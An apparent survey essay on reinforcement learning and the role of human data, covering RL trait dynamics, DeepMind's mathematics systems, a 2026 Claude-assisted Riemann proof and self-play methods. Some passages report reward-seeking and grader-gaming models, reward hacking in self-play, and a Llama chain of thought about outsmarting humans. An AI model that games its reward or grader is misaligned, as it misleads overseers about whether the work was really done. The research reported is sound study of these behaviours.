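Here π is the share of the model's answers that show the behaviour, A is the average advantage of those answers, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour spreads fastest if it is already common and earns more reward than the alternatives. In Beam's training, the model's behaviour before RL helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but some behaviours became much more or less common. Including their reward advantage improved the predictions.

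The rule helps explain why variety might matter. Suppose each type of task has its own useful trick, which the model uses in 10% of its attempts at that task and which does nothing elsewhere. The model also works out what the grader wants in 1% of its attempts at every task, and this earns the same advantage. If the amount of training is fixed and divided equally among the tasks, the average gain per batch at the start, in units of κη, is:

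| Number of task types | Each special trick | Working out what the grader wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The special trick grows ten times as fast as the general strategy when there is one type of task, but ten times as slowly when there are 100. If the general strategy started out ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many task types to grow as fast as the trick. This assumes that the strategy transfers perfectly between tasks, which may not be true of real models. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model, in which reward-seeking wins if the tasks are varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

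Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a mathematical framework for how traits spread during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested the framework on several RL setups, but those tests don't show that variety caused the change in o3, whose checkpoints differed in how much RL they had received. Honestly trying to do what the user asks also works across many tasks, so variety should favour reward-seeking over honest effort only where the grader rewards something the user didn't want.

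A trait that correlates with reward can also spread for a while during RL, even if it doesn't improve the model's answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked features of a model's internal activity while RL trained it on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it grew or shrank, although the size of the change varied. Strange words in a chain of thought could spread in the same way.

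None of these experiments removed human data. The early and late o3 checkpoints had the same pretraining but different amounts of RL, so the results concern the effects of more RL. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores how habits learned in pretraining and fine-tuning affect what RL amplifies. A direct test of the effect of human data would give the same RL to models pretrained on different amounts of human text.

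Training a language model on less human text might make its reasoning less readable, because the model would have weaker habits of human writing. It might also make the model less likely to become a reward-seeker. By Højmark and colleagues' definition, a reward-seeker has to represent its grader and act on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and language models can learn about graders by reading. AlphaGo Zero was trained entirely for reward, but nothing in its training encouraged it to represent anything beyond the Go board.

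## Mathematics and algorithm discovery, 2022 to 2026

A program that checks every step of a mathematical proof is very hard for a model to fool, unlike a grader that runs a few software tests. This reliable source of reward made mathematics an obvious place to try AlphaZero's method after board games. From 2022, DeepMind built a series of systems that learned mathematics or programming largely from program-generated data, but they relied on more human text as they took on a wider range of problems.

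### What replaces the rules, the opponent and the random start

Just as the rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, a proof checker can determine whether the steps of a mathematical proof are valid and whether the proof is complete. Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs, includes such a checker. People usually build a Lean proof out of tactics, small programs that each change what remains to be proved (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). To prove that some prime number is larger than n, for example, a first tactic might define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Lean adds p to the things the proof can use, and the next tactics must show that p is larger than n. When nothing remains to be proved,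 a core program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

Finding a substitute for the opponent is harder. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, and in self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, so the games stay challenging but winnable. A theorem doesn't get harder as the learner improves, and practising one theorem doesn't lead to all the others. The learner therefore needs a large supply of problems, including some that it can already solve.

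The starting policy also has to succeed occasionally, as R1-Zero's base model did. Random play is enough in Go, because a game between two random players still has a winner, but random text is almost never a valid Lean tactic. DeepMind therefore either chose a narrow problem in which random moves were legal or started with a network that had learned from human text.

### Matrix multiplication as a game

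AlphaTensor, from 2022, had the narrow task of finding faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes seven. His method saves more on larger matrices, because each matrix can be split into four blocks and the method applied to those blocks, then to the smaller blocks within them.

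*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a single-player game. If two 2 × 2 matrices have entries a1 to a4 and b1 to b4, their product has entries c1 to c4, where c1 = a1 × b1 + a2 × b3 and the others are similar. The tensor in AlphaTensor's name is a 4 × 4 × 4 cube with one cell for each combination of an a, a b and a c. A cell contains 1 if that a times that b is a term in the sum for that c, and 0 otherwise, so eight cells contain 1.

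In each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, which describe one multiplication:

m = (u1 × a1 + … + u4 × a4) × (v1 × b1 + … + v4 × b4)

The list w determines how much of m to add to each entry of the product. The game then subtracts u(i) × v(j) × w(k) from every cell (i, j, k). Once all the cells are zero, the moves make up a correct algorithm that uses one multiplication per move.

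The standard method clears one cell per move and takes eight moves. Strassen's method can begin with (a1 + a4) × (b1 + b4), which is added to both c1 and c4. This clears two of the 1s but puts −1 in six empty cells, so the number of non-zero cells rises from 8 to 12. Six more moves then clear them all. A player who always cleared as many cells as possible would never find this method, so AlphaTensor needed AlphaZero's combination of a value estimate and a search.

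AlphaTensor lost 1 point for each move. If it ran out of moves before clearing the cube, it lost more points based on an estimate of how many more moves it needed, so it could learn from games it did not finish. For most of the interesting sizes, each step had more than 10^12 possible moves, so the search considered only a sample.

AlphaTensor's best-known result is for multiplying 4×4 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying the new method recursively five times takes 47^5, or about 229 million, multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the multiplications needed for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. For 4×4 matrices it only equalled Strassen's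 49, though it found more than 14,000 different ways to do so.

Google DeepMind (2022) described AlphaTensor as starting without knowledge of existing algorithms. It rediscovered Strassen's method and Laderman's 1976 method for 3×3 matrices. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) treats these rediscoveries as a validation of the approach. But people had supplied the idea of describing matrix multiplication as a tensor, a network designed for such tensors, and a way of rewriting each problem in equivalent forms to give the program more variety.

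AlphaTensor also learned partly from examples, though a program made them. Breaking a tensor down into moves is hard, but choosing random moves and adding up their effects is easy and produces a tensor with a known solution. Fawzi and colleagues trained the network to imitate these solutions while it also learned by RL, which worked much better than either method alone. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) reports that training took a week on 64 TPUs and that DeepMind gave no estimate of how long the trained program had to run to find its algorithms.

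### Shorter sorting programs

AlphaDev applied a similar method to short programs that sort a few numbers. Larger sorting programs call these routines repeatedly, so programmers had already optimised them heavily. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which the player builds a program by adding one processor instruction at a time. The reward depends on whether the program sorts a set of test inputs correctly, and on how short or fast it is. For three numbers, the tests include every possible order.

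AlphaDev started from scratch and wrote a program that sorts three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human program. It matched the human program's 28 instructions for four numbers and needed 42 instead of 46 for five. The new routines are now part of a C++ standard library that several million people use.

AlphaDev saved one instruction in the three-number routine. The human program computed the smallest of A, B and C, although an earlier step had already made sure that B was no larger than C. The smallest of the three must then be the smaller of A and B, so this step can ignore C. AlphaDev had not learned from human programs, but programmers can easily check and explain what it found.

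### Theorems made by a program

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, got its practice problems from a program. The program drew random diagrams of points, lines and circles, and a deduction engine used fixed rules of geometry to work out what followed from each one. For every conclusion, the program then traced the proof back to the parts of the diagram it had used.

Some proofs needed a point that the theorem didn't mention, such as the midpoint of a side. Adding such a point is often the inventive step in a geometry proof, and the deduction engine couldn't do it alone. The program produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, and DeepMind trained a small language model on them, starting from random parameters. To solve a problem, the engine deduced what it could. If that didn't produce a proof, the model suggested a new point and the engine tried again.

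AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, the leading contest for high-school students. The best earlier program had solved 10, and an average gold medallist would solve about 26. AlphaGeometry's language model learned by imitating machine-generated proofs rather than through RL. People had written the deduction rules and the special language for describing diagrams, which limited the system to geometry.

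### AlphaProof: human text first, then reinforcement learning

AlphaProof, also from 2024, covered algebra, number theory and other subjects that can be written in Lean. It used far more human material than the earlier systems. Hubert and colleagues first pretrained a network with 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The resulting policy could write valid tactics and sometimes finish a proof.

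There were far too few problems in Lean for RL, so the team fine-tuned Google's Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language. It turned about 1 million human problems into 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative translations of the same problem. Mistranslated problems were still useful because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them. Unlike R1-Zero, AlphaProof needed no answer key, because Lean could check its proofs.

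RL then worked much as it does in AlphaZero, but with tactics instead of moves and an estimate of how hard the rest of the proof would be instead of the expected result of the game. Each tactic subtracted 1 point from the score. If a proof split into two parts that needed 3 and 8 more tactics, AlphaProof counted only the longer part, for a score of −8 instead of −11. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days, and made AlphaProof perform far better than the network that had only imitated people.

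For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test. A language model wrote many variants of the problem, some easier and some more general, and AlphaProof trained on them before trying the original again. For a problem about all whole numbers, a variant might ask only about even ones. Like an opponent in self-play, the variants provided practice near the learner's own level. On two sets of hard contest problems, extending the search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem raised the share solved by more than 10 percentage points, and training on variants added about 15 more.

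At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest. AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version of AlphaGeometry, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to four of six (Google DeepMind, July 2024). That score would have earned a human contestant a silver medal, though the computation took days and contestants get nine hours. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. The mathematician Jim Portegies complained to Scientific American about the delay of more than a year, which he saw as part of a wider retreat into secrecy.

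Hubert and colleagues call pretraining an "essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller collection of formal proofs. That is plausible, but they don't report training AlphaProof without pretraining, so the results can't show how much of the human material the system needed.

### Breadth came with human text

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses general-purpose language models. A person supplies an initial program and a separate program that scores candidates. Gemini models take some of the best programs so far and propose changes, the scoring program tests the results, and AlphaEvolve keeps the good ones for later rounds. The language models' parameters don't change, so AlphaEvolve improves its programs by search, not RL.

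AlphaEvolve also worked on open problems in mathematics, scheduling in Google's data centres and chip design. It returned to AlphaTensor's problem and found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor's method with 47 multiplications works only modulo 2, so AlphaEvolve's was the first to improve on the 49 in Strassen's method for complex matrices. The comparison with AlphaTensor is uneven because AlphaTensor used only small whole numbers in its moves, while AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers. Still, the result is no evidence that learning from human text limited AlphaEvolve's search.

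| System | Starting policy | Source of problems | Checker | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Random parameters | Matrix sizes chosen by people; random puzzles | Whether every cell is zero | Matrix multiplication and similar operations |
| AlphaDev (2023) | Random parameters | A few routines chosen by people | Test inputs and speed or length | Very short programs |
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | Random parameters, then machine-made proofs | Random diagrams | Deduction engine | Olympiad geometry |
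| AlphaProof (2024) | Human text and proofs | 1 million human problems, translated by machine | Lean | Most contest mathematics outside geometry |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | General language models | People with a problem to solve | Any scoring program | Any problem whose solutions a program can score |

The systems closest to tabula rasa were the narrowest. Their designers had to pose the problem in a form that a randomly initialized network could start learning from, and that form determined what the system could do. Because later systems learned from human text, they could start on almost any problem that people can state. They also had larger networks and more computation, so the table doesn't show that breadth requires human text.

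### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

In 2026, general language models began to solve famous open problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) lists OpenAI's results on the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem in September, followed by 706 significant results released together in October. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

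The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof in Lean, but no paper. The proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, which Williams thinks is probably more Lean code than people had ever written.

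A computer-checked proof could still prove the wrong statement or exploit a bug in the checker. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities ruled out both problems within a day. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The code also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both results on his university's computers.

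This work was about as far from tabula rasa as possible. Claude had learned from a vast amount of human writing, the code builds on Mathlib and published theorems, and a number theorist took part. Claude and the number theorist still proved something that mathematicians had failed to settle for 167 years. (Alessandro Maria Masullo had been showing colleagues a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which mathematicians were still checking in late November.) The proof is therefore evidence against the strongest form of the ceiling hypothesis, that a system which starts from human examples can't get beyond what people have achieved, but it provides no evidence about how well a system without those examples would do.

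However, nobody could read the proof from start to finish. Williams wrote on November 24 that its length, breadth and rough state made it impossible to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. The next day Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and the readable one has about 300,000.

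*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the compact edition also passed all of Rubinstein's checks. Computers had confirmed the whole argument before anyone had finished explaining it, and Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof in ordinary mathematical language, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide's November 22 draft is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 simpler hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

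### Solving a problem and understanding it

Two months before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned about this gap. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good test because people could solve it only by finding new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that if AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions, the ideas behind those solutions won't spread. By September 18, more than 7,000 people had signed.

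Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. He describes many of their proofs as messy and poorly motivated, even when they contain important new ideas, and considers writing down an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". Someone then has to make sense of the proofs, which is slow, unpleasant work that earns mathematicians little credit.

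Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, a human proof thousands of pages long, is already more than any one person can fully absorb. He wrote that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI system's proof, but that this isn't necessarily a fault.

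Nguyen's example is weaker than it looks, because people understood each part of the classification when they wrote it, whereas nobody may yet have understood any part of a machine's proof. But he is right that understanding can come afterwards, and the first version of Rubinstein's guide appeared one day after Alpöge's announcement. Much depends on whether anyone rewards the work of explaining proofs. Cohn expects the customs about credit to change, perhaps quickly.

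### Why the proofs are hard to read

The evidence suggests that training without human data is not what makes proofs unreadable. AlphaDev learned from no human programs, and the instruction it saved can be explained in a few sentences. In another problem, multiplying a special kind of matrix by a list of numbers, Fawzi and colleagues found a pattern in AlphaTensor's solutions for small cases, extended it to every size and proved it. Claude was trained on a great deal of human mathematics but still helped produce 17 million lines that nobody could follow.

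Even a human proof can grow enormously when a machine translates it into Lean. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude took 11 days to formalise Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some of the growth comes from the large body of earlier mathematics that Wiles relied on, which Lean also needs in full. The Riemann proof's length is therefore poor evidence that its ideas are alien to people. People can also write proofs that others can't follow, and Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the ABC conjecture, which other mathematicians have never fully understood.

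A better explanation is that the checker tests only whether a proof is correct. Lean accepted both the 17-million-line proof and the 76,000-line one, just as a reward for correct answers is the same whether the reasoning is clear or garbled. This allows unreadable proofs but doesn't make them inevitable. Mathlib's proofs must pass the same kernel, and people can read them because its human reviewers require more than correctness. Anthropic reports that when Claude found a smaller result about the zeta function's zeros, it also wrote the result up as a paper.

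A reward for brevity would help only to a limited extent. AlphaProof's reward fell by one point for each tactic, but a short proof may leave out steps a reader needs, and the readable edition of the Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one. Human text may matter most at this stage. A system trained only on Lean's proof checks could still learn to shorten a proof, since a program can count lines, but it would have no examples of which steps people find obvious or which need explaining.

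## Attempts to remove human text altogether, and the dispute over whether to

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned without worked solutions, but people had written most of its problems and reference answers. In 2025 several teams tried to remove those too, by having a language model set problems for itself. In September 2026 another team trained small models from random parameters without any human text. All these projects had to decide how to reward whatever sets the problems. This isn't an issue in Go, because an opponent that tries to win is a suitable challenge. But a language model can easily set problems that are impossible or meaningless.

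### Rewarding questions that get bad answers

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, removed the least. They started with a small Llama model from Meta that could already follow instructions, and did without only the requests that people would normally supply for further RL. The same model plays two roles. As the Challenger it writes requests, and as the Solver it answers each one several times. A separate reward model then scores the answers. If R(q, a) is the score of answer a to request q, V(q) is the average score for that request and V is the average over all requests, then:

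Solver's advantage = R(q, a) − V(q)

Challenger's advantage = V − V(q)

If answers score 5 on average but only 2 on one request, the Challenger's advantage for that request is +3. The Challenger therefore learns to write requests that the Solver answers badly.

The Challenger could get bad answers by making unreasonable requests. After 1,000 rounds, it was asking for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. A KL penalty discouraged strings of nonsense, but some runs still degenerated. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not that helped. The team fixed this by having the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7 on criteria such as whether the request was clear and the answer useful. They added this rating to both roles' rewards.

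GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original. Ties were possible, so an unchanged model would win a third of the time. Self-play raised the win rate to 40.6%, about the same as the 40.9% from RL on an existing set of instructions. Self-play after that RL raised it to 43.1%, although the model got worse at one set of typical chatbot requests.

Human judgement still entered through the reward model, which was trained on preference data. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward model limits how far this kind of self-play can go.

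### Problems that Python can check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had models write their own programming problems and used Python to check both the problems and the answers. Training started mostly from base models, with only one example supplied, a program that returns its input unchanged. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output, so the answer key is always right. The model may then have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.

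If s is the share of attempts in which the model solves a problem, the reward for proposing it is:

0 if s is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − s

For proposing a problem, the model gets 0.875 if it solves the problem in one of eight attempts and 0.5 if it solves it in four. It gets nothing for an impossible problem, which avoids the trouble with the submarine. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for problems that the model almost always fails. For solving, the model gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format.

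Each score below is an average across several programming and mathematics tests. The last column gives the best score among the compared models that started from the same base model and trained on problems people collected.

| Base model | Before RL | Absolute Zero | RL on collected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

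The paper's main claim is that Absolute Zero beat models trained on tens of thousands of human examples. Its best score was 1.8 points higher than theirs, but it came from a different base model. With the same base model, Absolute Zero clearly won one comparison and narrowly lost two, which is still impressive for a method that uses no collected problems. The Coder version also gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it had practised only on code.

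Some of the improvement may be ability that the base models already had. Other researchers had found that a related Qwen model improved a lot even with random rewards, while Llama models didn't, and Llama gained least here. Most of the gain came from practice with reliable answers rather than from learning to choose problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B model only to solve problems, and not to propose them, it still reached 45.4.

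During the Llama run, the model occasionally wrote worrying things in its chain of thought. In one passage it said its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that such systems still need oversight. The passage is weak evidence of a hostile goal. The training rewards the model for setting problems that are hard to solve, so the model could have been describing that task. Llama had also learned from human text, which contains plenty of stories about machines that outwit people. But nobody had asked for this language, and people have fewer chances to notice it when they don't choose the problems.

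### A model that marks its own work

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without an outside checker during training. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is:

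1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

A question earns a reward of 1 if five of the ten answers agree, and 0.2 if nine agree. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven answers agreed, and earns 1 for each answer that matches the majority.

After three rounds of R-Zero, the average score of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 42.6 to 49.9 on mathematics tests and from 26.3 to 31.2 on more general tests. The paper's abstract gives somewhat different gains. R-Zero did better than Absolute Zero in mathematics on all four base models, though Absolute Zero had trained on coding tasks.

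The improvement didn't last. The 4-billion-parameter model got worse in the fourth round, and a smaller one peaked after the first. The majority answers also became less reliable as the questions became harder. GPT-4o judged 79% of them correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. If six out of ten answers contain the same mistake and the other four are right, training reinforces the mistake and discourages the right answer. Voting had the same weakness in the chess networks that imitated weak players, where it removed scattered errors but not shared ones. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) treats a gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy as a sign of reward hacking.

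Huang and colleagues didn't prove that wrong answers caused the decline, but their results suggest that a model can't keep improving for long by relying on its own judgment. In *Position*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that self-play in general leads to progress only if the process that generates the data keeps adding information the model can learn.

Later projects brought in outside information. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the model writes and answers questions using a search tool. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's Challenger a few human examples to work from and mixes human problems into the Solver's training. Huang and colleagues themselves found that self-play worked well with human-labelled problems. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when trained on those problems after R-Zero than when trained on them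 alone.

### Pretraining on programs instead of text

All these models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two networks that have random parameters. One, the generator, writes programs in a tiny programming language in which any string of symbols will run. Each program outputs a series of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). One program that the generator wrote outputs 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. The other network, the learner, learns to predict each byte from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next token.

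*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) had already shown that training on the output of random computations can help a model predict real data. Cowsik and colleagues wanted the generator to learn which programs were most useful. They first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that the learner found hard to predict, but this would also reward random bytes, which are maximally hard to predict and contain nothing to learn.

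Their reward instead depends on how the learner's parameters have been changing. For each new sequence, the algorithm computes how training on it would change the parameters and compares that change with the direction they have moved over the latter half of training so far. The reward is higher when the change is larger and more closely aligned with that direction.

Suppose the learner has only two parameters, which have recently moved by 3 and 1. A sequence that would push them by 2 and 1 scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A sequence of noise might push them by 1 and −3, which scores 0. A sequence the learner has already mastered would barely move them, so it also scores close to 0. The real calculation also weights each parameter and ignores the sign of the total. The reward is therefore higher for sequences that build on what the learner has been able to learn.

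The learner never trained on natural data, but it got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech, music and DNA. Its loss, the average number of bits it needs to encode each byte, followed a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that the loss approaches, and A and α are constants. For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the floor. Published values of α for models trained directly on text are similar or somewhat lower. But a model that has never seen text has a higher floor, so these values don't mean self-play could replace text.

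Progress was much slower with programs chosen at random, so the generator was helping. By round 512 it had found programs that output Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which the researchers found in 164 million random programs. The learner could also reverse a string or add two numbers after a few examples in its input, although it had never trained on those tasks.

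### How far this is from a language model

The largest of these networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion, about 27,000 times as many. A version with 1 million parameters needed 5.34 bits per byte of web text, compared with 8 for blind guessing. Much of that improvement could come from the fact that text uses only a small part of the possible byte values. Predicting from English character frequencies alone would take between 4 and 5 bits, and large language models need less than 1. The 1-million-parameter network couldn't hold a conversation or answer a question.

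The "zero data" label also needs qualifying, because the team chose learning rates, batch sizes and the strength of a KL penalty by checking which settings gave the lowest average loss on web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this leaks some information about natural data into the experiment. A few settings can't teach a network English, and the network also improved on images and music, which played no part in choosing the settings. But without real data to test on, the researchers would have had no obvious way to know which settings worked.

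Cowsik and colleagues don't propose to replace human text. They say computation can supply patterns that appear in many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, but not facts about a particular world, such as the capital of France. They also tried self-play as a first stage before ordinary training. On recorded sounds, a network that had been through self-play needed 320 million tokens to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random parameters. But its final advantage was small, and the comparison leaves out the self-play itself.

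### The case for learning from experience

The best-known argument for moving away from human data comes from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton concluded from the history of AI, including chess and Go, that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into systems, which helped at first, but that general methods able to use more computing power, namely search and learning, eventually outperformed them. Cowsik and colleagues describe their work as extending this lesson to training data.

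In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton apply a similar argument to language models. They expect developers to run out of human data good enough to improve a strong model, and point out that human data can't contain undiscovered theorems or technologies. They also argue that a model that imitates people picks up the mistakes of their time. An AI trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by testing ideas against the world, and without that feedback a model becomes an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

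They want agents that learn continuously over months or years, act directly on computers and instruments, and receive rewards based on measured results. A system looking for stronger materials, for example, could learn from strength tests instead of experts' opinions of its proposals.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" leaves room for human data. It argues that imitation "in isolation" probably can't reach superhuman ability in many important areas, a claim few of its critics would dispute. Two of its main examples, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's models, learned from human text first. According to the paper, AlphaProof was given about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own.

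Sutton made a sharper claim in June 2026, arguing that supervised generative AI cannot make discoveries. He and Silver now each have a company. Sutton's, Oak Lab, shares its name with OaK, his proposed design for agents that set themselves problems and learn from experience for as long as they run. Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, usually a start-up's first large investment. The money is a sign of investors' confidence in Silver's record with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but it isn't evidence that the same approach will work outside games.

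### Does starting from human data limit the result?

This dispute returns to the ceiling hypothesis. Both sides can accept that imitation alone rarely takes a system far beyond the people it copies, as work on Go and chess suggests. They disagree about whether human data still holds a system back once it starts learning from results.

No experiment has shown that it does. Levent Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows that a model trained on human text can help people go beyond what they have achieved.

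Whether the proof refutes Sutton's claim depends on what counts as supervised. Today's leading models learn by RL as well as by imitation, so Sutton could reply that any discoveries came from trial and error, with human text only as the starting point. He would then keep his claim about imitation but concede most of what defenders of pretraining want.

Pretraining could still limit a model by making some lines of reasoning too rare for RL to reward. To find out how much this matters, researchers would need an equally capable system trained without human data, and none exists for language and general reasoning.

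### Can a system manage without a human start?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has defended pretraining as a practical substitute for evolution. Animals are born with abilities that evolution built into their brains over millions of generations. A newborn zebra, for example, can run within hours, too soon to have learned by trial and error. Rerunning evolution on a computer isn't feasible, but developers can give a network a useful starting point by training it to imitate text from the internet. In 2025 Karpathy called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning that it does a similar job in a cruder way.

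Sutton's supporters can correctly answer that intelligence evolved without human text to copy, but that doesn't make the process practical. The experiments so far mostly support Karpathy on this point. A language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, and AlphaStar learned very slowly without human replays. OpenAI Five and AlphaZero did not start from human play, but they had exact simulators and, in OpenAI Five's case, many handmade rewards. The study by Cowsik and colleagues is the best evidence for Sutton's side, because its learner acquired some general skills from computation alone. It is unknown whether its power law would continue all the way to a useful model, which would be an enormous extrapolation.

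A related objection is that human data tends to change form when researchers remove it. The recent experiments all still depended on human work:

| Method | What it removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play | Requests for further RL | Text, instruction training and preference data |
| Absolute Zero | Collected problems and answers | Text, Python and the three kinds of problem |
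| R-Zero | Collected problems and any outside checker | Text and the decision to practise mathematics |
| Self-Play Pretraining | Text and all other natural data | The programming language, the reward and the method of tuning |

Even the last of these borrowed from human programmers. Cowsik and colleagues added ten shortcuts to their language, based on common patterns in programs people write in it, because these seemed to make self-play more efficient. They also compared self-play with training on strings from artificial grammars, which people had designed with a nested structure like that of language. The grammars worked better for text and code, while self-play worked better for images, music and speech.

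The experiments still have a point despite this objection, because a programming language is far smaller than the internet and contains no human opinions about physics. But the objection means that "no human data" is a poor measure of how much people contributed to a system.

### Where would the goals come from?

In Go, the rules define winning, but an assistant that learns from experience needs another definition of success. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network would combine measurements from the world into this reward, according to what the user asks for. If someone wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust how the network combines the measurements, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning.

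They think this would make mistakes easier to correct. If an agent told to maximise paperclip production began to alarm people, signs of their concern would change its reward before it did serious damage. They compare this with how people revise the targets they set for one another, and admit that the approach can't guarantee success.

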